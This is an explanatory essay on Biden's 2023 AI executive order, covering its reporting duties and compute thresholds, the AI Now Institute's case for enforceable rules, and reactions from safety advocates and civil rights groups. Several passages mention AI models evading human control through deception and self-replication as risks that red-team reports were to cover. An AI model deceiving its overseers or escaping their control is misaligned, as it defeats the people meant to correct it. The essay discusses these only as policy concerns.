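# The AI Now Institute's response to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

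## What the executive order required

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The order gave federal departments dozens of tasks, on subjects including biological weapons and visas for engineers, and directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest AI models to report on their work. The AI Now Institute is a policy research group concerned with AI's effects on workers, civil rights and market power. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, praised the order's attention to those subjects and asked for strong enforcement. How much of the order could be enforced depends on the wording of each part and whom it bound.

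The AI Now Institute was founded in 2017 and has been independent since mid-2022. It is funded by foundation grants and takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. Its stated aim is to turn AI away from commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and a lack of public accountability. In 2023, Amba Kak was its executive director and Myers West its managing director. They used those titles in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), their evidence to a House subcommittee twelve days before Biden signed the order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, invited the institute's leaders in 2021 to advise it on AI.

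An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can tell a department how to use powers that Congress has already granted, and by when. It cannot create new powers, approve spending or pass a statute, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, according to the tracker kept by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The closing provisions of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the usual limits: agencies must act within existing law and available funds, and nobody gains a right to sue the government over the order. Near the start, the order defines "agency" to exclude independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC, which Congress gave some independence from the president. Biden could therefore instruct the Secretary of Labor but only encourage the FTC, and the order's verbs reflect that difference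 throughout.

### The voluntary commitments

Before the order, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability) joined them on 12 September. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to test products before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, by watermarks or other means, and to share information about risks and vulnerabilities.

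Another law firm, Jones Day, described these commitments as "non-binding" in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The commitments themselves carried no penalty for a company that skipped a promised test. In its July announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. In September, the pledges were regarded as a "bridge" to government action, according to Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023).

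### Reporting by the largest developers

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one, to report to the government on an ongoing basis.

Under the order's definition, such a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels). It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The White House gave three examples of this last condition: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,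 automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, explained in his contribution to CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) that this is because a few hundred dollars of further training can often remove them.

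Developers had to report on three things:

- their current and planned training of such models, with the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's weights (another name for the parameters, and in effect the model itself), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm, along with any measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

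The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was written, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. On a plain reading, a company that had not run such tests had no results to report.

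The order also required any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Commerce was to work out which models and clusters should count. Scharre told Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that experts did not know how to identify the sufficiently dangerous ones. So the order supplied interim thresholds in a quantity that developers can measure, the amount of computation:

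| What counts | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because a narrow model of biology can be dangerous at a much smaller size. In the same CNAS notes, Tim Fist pointed to work in which researchers used a system for finding medicines to look for harmful compounds instead.

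The general threshold was meant to exclude every model then in existence. Scharre estimated from leaked information that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took roughly 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Reaching the threshold from there would take about 2.3 doublings, or just under two years at Scharre's figure of one doubling every ten months. At the six-month doubling time that Henshall cited from the research group Epoch, it would take about fourteen months. Either way, the duty would first apply to the next generation of models. Scharre also called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, and Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists saw an incentive for companies to get similar performance from training runs just below the threshold.

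These requirements rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president influence domestic industry for national security. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that using the act to force disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to challenge in court, though he doubted that companies already cooperating with the government would sue. Another provision, based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity.

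The reporting was compulsory, so the order was not entirely voluntary. A developer had to hand over its test results, good or bad, but section 4.2 set no safety standard that a model had to meet, and nothing in the text made release depend on the results. Scharre noted that companies did not need regulatory approval before deployment, and experts disagreed over what would happen if a model failed its tests.

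Under the 2023 commitments, companies promised to red-team their models but had no legal duty to do so. The order required companies above its reporting threshold to disclose their red-teaming results, after which they could carry on. An enforceable rule on conduct would forbid something, such as releasing a model that had not met a stated standard, and would give a public body the power to check compliance and punish breaches. Biden's order contains no such rule for AI models. It comes closest in section 4.3, on critical infrastructure such as power and water, which told the Department of Homeland Security to add AI risk guidance to its safety guidelines for operators. Officials were then to take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

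### What the thresholds caught and what they missed

A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs never use the whole capacity. At 40% use, the same job takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and at the 30% that Fist considered typical, just under 40 days. He estimated that such a cluster would need around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. A developer with half as many chips could train the same model in twice the time and would still have to report the model, but not the cluster.

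In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, submitted to a Senate subcommittee in December, Myers West and Kak (2023) described errors in the screening of rental applicants. Criminal background checks that tolerated small differences in spelling turned up the wrong person's records, such as a Johnsen's for a Johnson, and people lost apartments they were well qualified to rent.

If a company trained a tenant-screening model with 10^18 operations, it would use one hundred-millionth of the threshold. If landlords then ran a million applicants through the model and it wrongly rejected 2% of them, 20,000 people would be wrongly denied housing, but section 4.2 would not require anyone to report it. That would be true even if the error rate were 50%, because the thresholds don't take into account how many people a model harms. The model also wouldn't fit the order's definition of a dual-use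 foundation model, since it does one narrow job and has nothing to do with weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control.

### Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy

Section 7.3 of the order dealt with tenant screening. It required the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development to issue guidance within 180 days on how screening systems may violate the Fair Housing Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and other federal laws. It encouraged the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent regulator, to do the same. The guidance would explain how existing law applied to landlords and screening companies, and the order gave them no new duties.

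In much of the rest of its treatment of harms from AI already in use, the order likewise directs a cabinet department to write something, asks an independent regulator to consider something, and sets no new rule for the private company whose system causes the harm.

The order required the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market, and the Secretary of Labor to report on how well existing programmes could support people who lose their jobs to it. The Secretary also had to publish principles and best practices for employers, covering job losses, pay, health and safety, and the data that employers collect on their staff. Employers did not have to follow them, and the heads of other agencies had only to "consider" encouraging their adoption. The order also told the Secretary to issue guidance making clear that employers who monitor work with AI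 must still pay for all hours worked, which was already a legal requirement under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938.

The civil rights provisions were stronger where the government used AI or provided the funding. The order directed that agencies "shall" use their civil rights offices to prevent and address discrimination by AI in federal programmes and benefits. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan on the automated systems that states and localities use to administer benefits, to promote such things as notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, from bail and sentencing to predictive policing. The Secretary of Labor also had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The wording on mortgage lending was weaker,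 only encouraging the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring lenders to check their underwriting models for bias, "as they deem appropriate".

Consumer protection depended most on independent regulators, which Biden could not command. Section 8 encourages them to consider using their full range of authorities against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, and to consider new rules. Section 5.3, on competition, obliges the heads of agencies developing AI policy to use their powers against the concentrated control of key inputs, but the FTC "is encouraged to consider", as it deems appropriate, whether to use its own. Summaries have sometimes overstated this. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) says that the section "instructs" the FTC to use its rulemaking authority. The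 distinction matters for a group like AI Now because the FTC could already investigate companies and take them to court, and the order added nothing to those powers and could not compel the FTC to use them. Health falls to a cabinet department, so Biden could give orders there, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to set up a task force on AI and a programme to record clinical errors that AI causes.

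The order's privacy provisions applied almost entirely to the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers and ask the public how to improve agencies' privacy assessments. The standards institute was to write guidelines for agencies on differential privacy, a mathematical technique for sharing facts about a group while limiting what can be learned about any one member. The National Science Foundation was to fund a research network on privacy technology. None of these provisions limited what data private companies could collect about their customers or staff, or how long they could keep it.

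### The government's own use of AI

The order's firmest rules on conduct are in section 10 and apply to federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget had 150 days to issue guidance. Among other things, the guidance would require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and would set "required minimum risk-management practices" for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, these practices should include consulting the public, checking data quality, assessing and reducing discriminatory effects, giving notice that AI is in use, monitoring continuously, and providing human consideration and remedies for people who receive an adverse decision. Agencies would also have to report publicly on their compliance.

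This came close to what the tenant in the example above would have wanted from a screening company, but the guidance had gaps. It did not cover AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum. For AI that agencies buy from contractors, the order asked OMB for recommendations on how to apply the minimum practices. The people those practices were meant to protect also could not use the order to enforce them. If an agency ignored the guidance and its system wrongly cut off someone's benefits, that person would need a right to sue under another law.

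## What AI Now said, and its case for enforceable rules

Myers West commented on the order in a text message to a reporter, and the AI Now Institute posted the comment on its website. She welcomed the White House's attention to labour, civil rights, privacy and competition, which she called "the issues that matter most to the public". She said the order underlined that nobody can deal with AI's future risks without adequately dealing with the present. She also called for "strong enforcement", arguing that companies were trying to set a "self-regulatory tone" and that "industry cannot be left to lead the conversation" about AI's effects on the public.

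Myers West did not mention dual-use foundation models, compute thresholds or the reporting duty, and she did not specify which laws she wanted enforced. She probably meant laws already in force, because the order created very few duties for private companies. AI Now had asked for that in August in *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), a policy framework it wrote with the campaign groups Accountable Tech and EPIC. Their first demand was that agencies vigorously enforce existing law on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. They singled out the FTC's remedy of forcing companies to delete algorithms trained on "ill-gotten data" as a real deterrent.

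Three days after Biden signed the order, Amba Kak spoke at the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned that a handful of companies were entrenching their dominance, and cited the order's language on the FTC as a sign of momentum against that dominance. Both of AI Now's leaders thus spoke favourably of the order in the week it was signed.

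### A later criticism of the reporting duty

A year later, AI Now's staff directly criticised the reporting duty. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) did so in *Mind the Gap*, a paper on the military use of commercial AI models for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. (Heidy Khlaaf works at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker at the messaging service Signal.) They described the order as an intervention of "unclear efficacy" that focused on "self-reporting requirements". They argued that computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do, because developers can build equally capable copies of large models with less of it. They added that almost no existing model passed the threshold, so the order missed the models that armed forces were already using, while policymakers fixed on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

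The point about computing power is fair, and Scharre had made it too. The complaint about coverage is weaker, because the White House had aimed the threshold at future models and left national security systems to be dealt with separately. The order's definition of a dangerous model also named cyberattacks and escape from human control, which Khlaaf and colleagues passed over. Their paper shows that by October 2024 Myers West thought the thresholds were the wrong tool, but it isn't evidence of what she thought of them when she sent her text message. The paper's remedies, such as keeping personal data out of training and separating military models from commercial ones, address a different problem from the wrongly rejected tenant's.

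### The argument in five steps

AI Now's wider case for enforceable rules is spread over several texts from 2023 and 2024, most of them about something other than the order. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems already in use are harming people.
2. Telling the government about a model does not stop the harm.
3. When companies help to design the tests, they set the terms on which others judge them.
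4. Attention to future risks displaces action on present harms.
5. Lawmakers should therefore make companies prove that their systems are not harmful before releasing them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which AI Now signed during the Bletchley summit, refers to a decade's worth of evidence of present harms, covering discrimination, security and privacy failures, and damage to competition. Some of the harm starts in general-purpose models themselves. In April 2023 Kak, Myers West and five other researchers noted in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), a brief for European lawmakers, that such models had memorised and reproduced phone numbers, addresses and medical documents.

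Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe can accept all of this and still think that a possible disaster for everyone matters more than harms that are certain but affect fewer people. At the summit, Kak answered by citing Vice President Kamala Harris's remark that the risk is already existential for an elderly person denied healthcare coverage or someone falsely imprisoned because of facial recognition. The remark conveys how bad these harms are for the people who suffer them, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its limited effort between the two kinds of risk.

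### What disclosure can do

Reporting was compulsory under the order, which is an obvious objection to AI Now's argument. Dougall and Ostrowski wrote that the order "mandates" the sharing of safety tests. But release did not depend on the results, so the requirement ensured, at most, that officials would know about them.

AI Now's *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* warns that without standard documentation, regulators would be "left in the dark". AI Now took this much further in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of the Food and Drug Administration, the agency that approves medicines in the United States. AI Now argued that before the agency existed, much of the drug industry was as opaque as AI is now. Companies researched how their drugs worked because they needed the evidence to enter the market. Similar documentation requirements for AI would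 be "a step-change from the current accountability vacuum", partly because agencies could use the records when they later investigated a company.

So AI Now thought that disclosure could reduce harm, at least indirectly. The effect depends on what companies disclose and what the recipient can do with it. Drug companies give the FDA large numbers of internal documents, which it reformats for the public, and they can't market a drug without its approval. Section 4.2 of the White House order required companies to report to the government but made no provision for publishing the reports. It did not list training data as something to report, although AI Now considered documentation of that data the minimum needed to evaluate products built on a model. The claim that disclosure does not stop harm is too strong as a general rule, but it is fairly accurate for the reporting duty in Section 4.2.

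### Who sets the tests

Earlier in 2023, Myers West had welcomed federal regulators' new interest in AI but warned people not to "confuse the right noises for enforceable regulation". AI Now posted this press comment under the headline *Joe Biden wants hackers' help to keep AI chatbots in check*, which referred to a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON convention that August. The day before the event, Accountable Tech (2023) released the Zero Trust framework, which it billed as an "antidote to self-regulation".

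In that framework, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC rejected any regime that depends on voluntary compliance or hands key parts of the process to industry. This included complex schemes that rely mainly on audits, especially audits by the company itself or by a contractor it pays. In their view, these schemes strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. Kak raised similar doubts about the testing that companies agreed to at Bletchley. She welcomed the move towards independent tests before release, but called the voluntary consensus "fragile". She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that cut its profits, and whether outside evaluators would have the money, access and legal protection to do the job.

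The content of a test matters as well as who runs it. Kak, Myers West and their co-authors had warned European lawmakers that narrow benchmarks could turn regulation into a "superficial checkbox exercise". They gave the example of facial recognition, where high overall accuracy can hide much worse results for minorities. Suppose a company tests a system on 1,000 faces, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. If the system correctly identifies 99% of the majority faces and 80% of the minority ones, its overall score is (891 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 97.1%, which would pass a test with a 95% pass mark.

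In the companies' defence, they know their models best, and nobody can test a model thoroughly without their cooperation. The order also required a public body to write the guidance on red-teaming. Drug companies, too, run and pay for the trials that AI Now holds up as an example, but they do so under protocols they have submitted to the FDA, which then decides whether they may sell the drug. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved, according to Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC.

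A test can therefore still have value when industry is involved. But companies control the process when they choose the tests and no public body can fail a company. This was the case under the 2023 voluntary commitments and, despite the public guidance on testing, under much of section 4.2 of the order.

### Does future risk crowd out present harm?

In her comment on the order, Myers West treated work on present harms as a condition for handling future ones. The signatories of the Ada Lovelace Institute communique gave a reason for this view when they wrote that society will be unprepared for tomorrow's problems without the institutions, laws and powers it needs for today's. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so at least some AI safety advocates could share the position.

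AI Now and its partners went further in the Zero Trust framework, writing that industry leaders had "played up the long-term threat of human extinction" as one of several ways to delay accountability. Versions of this charge were common in 2023, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct it premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct it, the charge is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future, all at the expense of people harmed now. They found no evidence that such talk had caused the increase in investment. A simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, so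 he has a side in the dispute, but the point about causation doesn't depend on his affiliation.

In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found that exposure to stories of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about current harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence that such stories don't distract individuals from current harms. It leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention, and AI Now's complaint was about institutions.

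Biden's order itself counts against the claim. Four of its eight policy sections dealt with workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and the sections on competition and the government's own use of AI covered more of AI Now's concerns. Myers West praised it for this. A defender of the claim could argue that the order's firmest demand on private companies, a reporting duty, concerned future risks, while tenants and employees mostly got guidance. But Biden could use only existing statutes, and the reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns national security.

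AI Now had a better example of delay in the Senate. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* reports that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held a series of closed-door "insight forums" in 2023, which led to a white paper in May 2024. Kak and Myers West responded that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and that the resulting proposals were "no substitute for enforceable law". They blamed a private process dominated by industry, and did not mention fear of extinction.

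The claim about displaced attention is the weakest step in AI Now's argument, and the argument doesn't need it. If existing systems are harming people and reporting doesn't stop the harm, there is a case for enforceable rules whether or not anyone has been distracted.

### Proof before release, and the problem of large models

AI Now wanted to regulate large models more heavily than Biden did. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had effectively exempted developers of general-purpose AI, because it attached duties to particular high-risk uses. In a brief, Kak, Myers West and their co-authors objected that a company building, say, a CV-screening tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or fix what is wrong with it. They also opposed a later draft that would have let developers escape responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in the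 instructions. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief, according to AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

The Zero Trust framework called for "a strong set of pre-deployment requirements" for large-scale models and automated decision systems. A company would have to identify reasonably foreseeable harms, explain how it would reduce them and show that the system worked as advertised. Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving the system, and would then publish a version of the documentation in a federal database. In their response to Schumer, Kak and Myers West repeated the central demand for rules requiring companies to demonstrate safety before release.

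It is fairly clear how this could work for tenant screening. A regulator could ask how often the software matches applicants to somebody else's criminal record, set a maximum rate and keep the product off the market until the seller met it. A general-purpose model is much harder, because people will use it for things that neither its developer nor the regulator has thought of. AI Now conceded this in its 2024 study of the FDA. It said that approval before release was potentially the most powerful kind of intervention but suited finished applications best, and that applying it to base models raised "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying all the possible harms in advance. AI Now suggested that financial regulation, which addresses systemic risk, might be a better guide for base models.

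This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 brief, in which Kak and Myers West had argued that some risks of general-purpose models "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". If so, approving applications one at a time will miss those risks, and regulators most need proof about the general-purpose models themselves, where companies can least easily supply it. Requiring approval would also hinder competition, which is awkward for a group that wants to break up concentrated power in AI. The study described the FDA as a clear example of regulatory hurdles hindering competition, and its introduction raised the possibility that a licensing scheme of the kind Microsoft had lobbied for would favour incumbents.

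The AI Now Institute did not resolve these difficulties in 2024. It wanted, at a minimum, mandatory documentation of base models, including their training data. This is also a reporting requirement, but AI Now wanted it as a basis for evaluating the products that other companies build on those models.

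## How AI safety advocates and civil rights groups received the order

People who feared catastrophe from AI mostly liked the order. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and believes that superintelligent systems could kill everyone, summed up their reaction as "cautious optimism". After reading the full text, he concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". Developers training models above the compute threshold had to report their training runs and precautions, but otherwise, he wrote, you "can do what you want".

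Mowshowitz was optimistic about what the order might lead to. The federal government had accepted the amount of computation as a way to identify potentially dangerous models, and he knew of no workable alternative. He thought the threshold was well placed because a lower one would have met more resistance and a higher one would have had too little effect. Later rules could build on it, for instance by requiring safety measures before a company released a very large model. He noted that the order contained nothing on licensing or on legal liability for developers. He also understood why someone might worry that people would mistake the order for real action and do nothing further.

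The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* responded similarly. In May the center had published a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The newsletter welcomed the "visibility" that disclosure gave the White House, but pointed out that companies would not have to adopt adequate safety practices. It also highlighted a stronger measure, which would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from laboratories that check whether customers have asked for a dangerous pathogen, which not all of them do. Mowshowitz called the DNA provisions the closest thing in the document to a restriction, though they did not restrict AI developers.

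Some of the warmest comments on the safety provisions came from policy analysts who were not mainly concerned with catastrophe. In reactions that CNAS (2023) published on the day of the signing, Paul Scharre called the notification and testing requirements "vital steps", despite his doubts about compute as a measure of capability. He said they would ensure rigorous testing of the most powerful systems before release, but the order did not require any model to pass the tests.

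Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, was "pleasantly surprised" that the threshold had survived. He argued that regulators can't write rules for general models one use at a time, because these models acquire abilities that are hard to predict. He considered a threshold the light-touch approach because it identifies the few laboratories that need special oversight.

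### What would follow a failed test

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the day after the signing that companies would have to describe their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough". She promised to hold them accountable, but the order did not explain how. Henshall asked several experts what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed.

Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, found this "totally unclear". She saw the reporting duty as the government's request for more information in an odd situation, in which companies were telling it that they didn't know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous. Hammond expected officials to go much further and block the model's release, or even order the company to delete it, because the Defense Production Act can force companies to stop making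 things as well as to start. Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, thought that using the act against an unsafe developer "would be a stretch" and might bring a legal challenge.

Toner was right about the text of the order. To stop a model, officials would need a standard for calling it dangerous and the legal power to act. The order set no such standard, and the legal power depended on a reading of the act that was disputed even when used only to require disclosure. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2024, the chair said that using the act to require reports appeared to be "quite frankly, illegal", and that the attorneys general of 20 states agreed. An order to delete a model would have been much easier to challenge on those grounds.

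Reporting could still change what companies did. Tim Fist, Scharre's colleague at CNAS, didn't know whether the government could block an unsafe model, but expected the measures to push companies in a safer direction. A developer that knows officials will read its test results has a reason to fix problems before reporting them, but also a reason to run fewer tests. Mowshowitz shared the worry about fewer tests, but thought a company with none to report would stand out.

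### The case for licensing

Safety advocates had already asked Congress for much more than reports. *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (Encode Justice and Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter to eight members of Congress dated five days before Biden's order, called for a federal licensing system. Encode Justice was a movement of nearly 900 young people, and the Future of Life Institute had called in March for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

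Their licences would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would check for bias and discrimination, and also for the risk that a system could escape human control or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to show that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its likely benefits outweighed its risks. A new federal body, similar to the agency that regulates car safety, would run the scheme.

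This is close to the proof before release that AI Now and its partners had demanded in August. The two groups rejected what they called the "false choice" between present and future harms. A tenant-screening model far below Biden's threshold might well have needed one of their licences. They also wrote that industry voices "should not dominate the conversation", and Myers West said nearly the same about the order a few days later.

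Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had gone into more detail the day before the letter, at one of the Senate forums that AI Now later dismissed as a stalling tactic. In his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) argued that existing regulators could often handle narrow AI in their own sectors with minor adjustments. He wanted a central authority for general-purpose systems because they cut across those sectors. He also wanted their developers to be liable for harm, and no approval for systems beyond human control until adequate safeguards existed.

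Biden's order included something close to one item on Tegmark's list, the registration of large training runs and computing clusters. The absence of licensing is weak evidence of what Biden wanted, because, as Fist noted in CNAS's reactions, anyone hoping for "more toothy regulation" would probably have to wait for Congress.

### Civil rights groups and ethics researchers

The day after the signing, the White House (2023) published a collection of favourable comments. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was "gratified" that the administration had taken the civil rights community's concerns seriously. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, applauded the central place of workers' rights in the order. EPIC (2023), AI Now's partner on the Zero Trust framework, applauded the order in its own statement.

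The praise a government selects is a poor sample of reactions to its order. CNBC's *Biden’s AI order didn’t go far enough to address fairness* (2023) reports that Wiley also said the order must not be "the only step" and that Congress still needed to consider legislation.

Much of the criticism concerned the police and the security services, which Myers West had not mentioned. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the group had "deep concerns" about those parts of the order, including a push to find areas where AI could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate. He thought officials should first ask whether to use an algorithm for a given service at all and, if so, audit it beforehand for discrimination and check that it worked.

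Caitlin Seeley George of the campaign group Fight for the Future (2023) saw a "gaping hole" in the order's treatment of policing, because it mainly asked agencies for reports instead of setting rules. She wanted to ban AI decisions in hiring and firing, identifying suspects, sentencing, parole and military action, and saw no sense in writing "best practices" for decisions she thought nobody should automate. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found the draft rules for ordinary agencies fairly robust. But in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), she called the exemptions for national security and intelligence "huge loopholes" and complained that it was unclear exactly which systems they covered.

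Joy Buolamwini, whose research exposed racial and gender bias in facial analysis software, founded the Algorithmic Justice League. In Marketplace's *Biden’s executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023), she praised the order as "quite comprehensive" but wanted a federal guarantee that nobody would need a face scan to use a government service. Her group's reports from travellers suggested that many people didn't know they could refuse scans at airports.

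At an event in New York, she said the order also did too little to provide penalties or remedies when AI harms people. The order's text supports this criticism. Guidance from the housing department might help prevent mistakes by tenant-screening companies, but the order gave wrongly rejected tenants no new legal claim.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the order's reliance on red-teaming, which she compared to "whack-a-mole". Developers train a model, think of possible problems and fix the ones they find, so problems that nobody thinks of remain. She preferred forward-looking methods such as disaggregated evaluation, which breaks results down instead of averaging them and so would expose the face-recognition failures that AI Now had warned of. Mitchell slightly understated the order's range, because section 4.1 also called for benchmarks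 and audits, but these focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and did not address her concern about fairness.

Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern business school came closest to AI Now's argument about priorities. He found "a lot to like" in the order, but feared that by addressing almost every imaginable risk, the administration would fail to put present dangers ahead of "speculative concerns about existential threats". He thought the best way to prepare for future threats was to deal with existing risks such as deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud. He didn't name any measure against present harms that officials had dropped in favor of work on future ones. He also warned that the order should not distract from the need for legislation, a concern similar to the danger Mowshowitz had acknowledged.

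### Regulating models or applications

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, thought the reporting duty wrongly targeted AI technology instead of its applications. In a statement to a Senate forum, he described the technology as "essentially a piece of math" with many possible uses, one of which is software for medical diagnosis. He wrote that regulating large models made as much sense as regulating high-horsepower motors. *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, an article from his company DeepLearning.AI, proposed regulating applications with known risks instead, such as underwriting tools, healthcare devices and autonomous vehicles.

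Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, gave an example of a dangerous system that a computation threshold would miss. Someone could train an image-recognition model with under 100 million parameters to classify people by ethnicity, then install it on a robot dog armed with a gun. The resulting killing machine would need a tiny fraction of a large language model's computation.

Ng also expected small firms without compliance departments to reach the threshold eventually. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," he wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3.14×10^23 operations to train. A developer working at that scale would have to increase its training compute 318-fold, or double it about 8.3 times, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. At one doubling every six months, that would take a little over four years. But the order required Commerce to update the technical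 conditions regularly, so the government could raise the threshold before small firms reached it.

Mowshowitz replied that the distinction between technology and application no longer holds once a model is capable enough. If a company publishes such a model's weights, he argued, other people can modify it and use it for anything it can do, and a ban on certain uses won't stop those who mean harm. Regulators could police uses only by checking the commands people gave to every powerful system. He thought it much less intrusive to monitor the few places with enough chips to train one. He was also wary of raising the threshold, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. He pointed out that most of the order already dealt with applications.

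Both have a point, but about different systems. An underwriting tool causes harm in one line of business, where a regulator can find the lender and order changes, so Ng's approach suits it. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a single use that the regulator missed could be a disaster. Ng thought such dangers "overhyped", so the disagreement over thresholds was partly about how likely catastrophe was. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) softened his position and accepted a new order on frontier models as "a reasonable compromise", because AI that finds software flaws posed "a legitimate risk". That order relied on companies to share their models voluntarily.

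### Where AI Now agreed and differed

AI Now was closer to Mowshowitz than to Ng on what to regulate. Like the Future of Life Institute, it wanted rules for both models and applications, though the risks it saw in the models themselves included leaks of personal data. It disagreed with Mowshowitz about which models deserved the most attention. He accepted the amount of computation as a rough guide to a model's danger, but AI Now's staff rejected that measure in 2024 when examining models already in military use.

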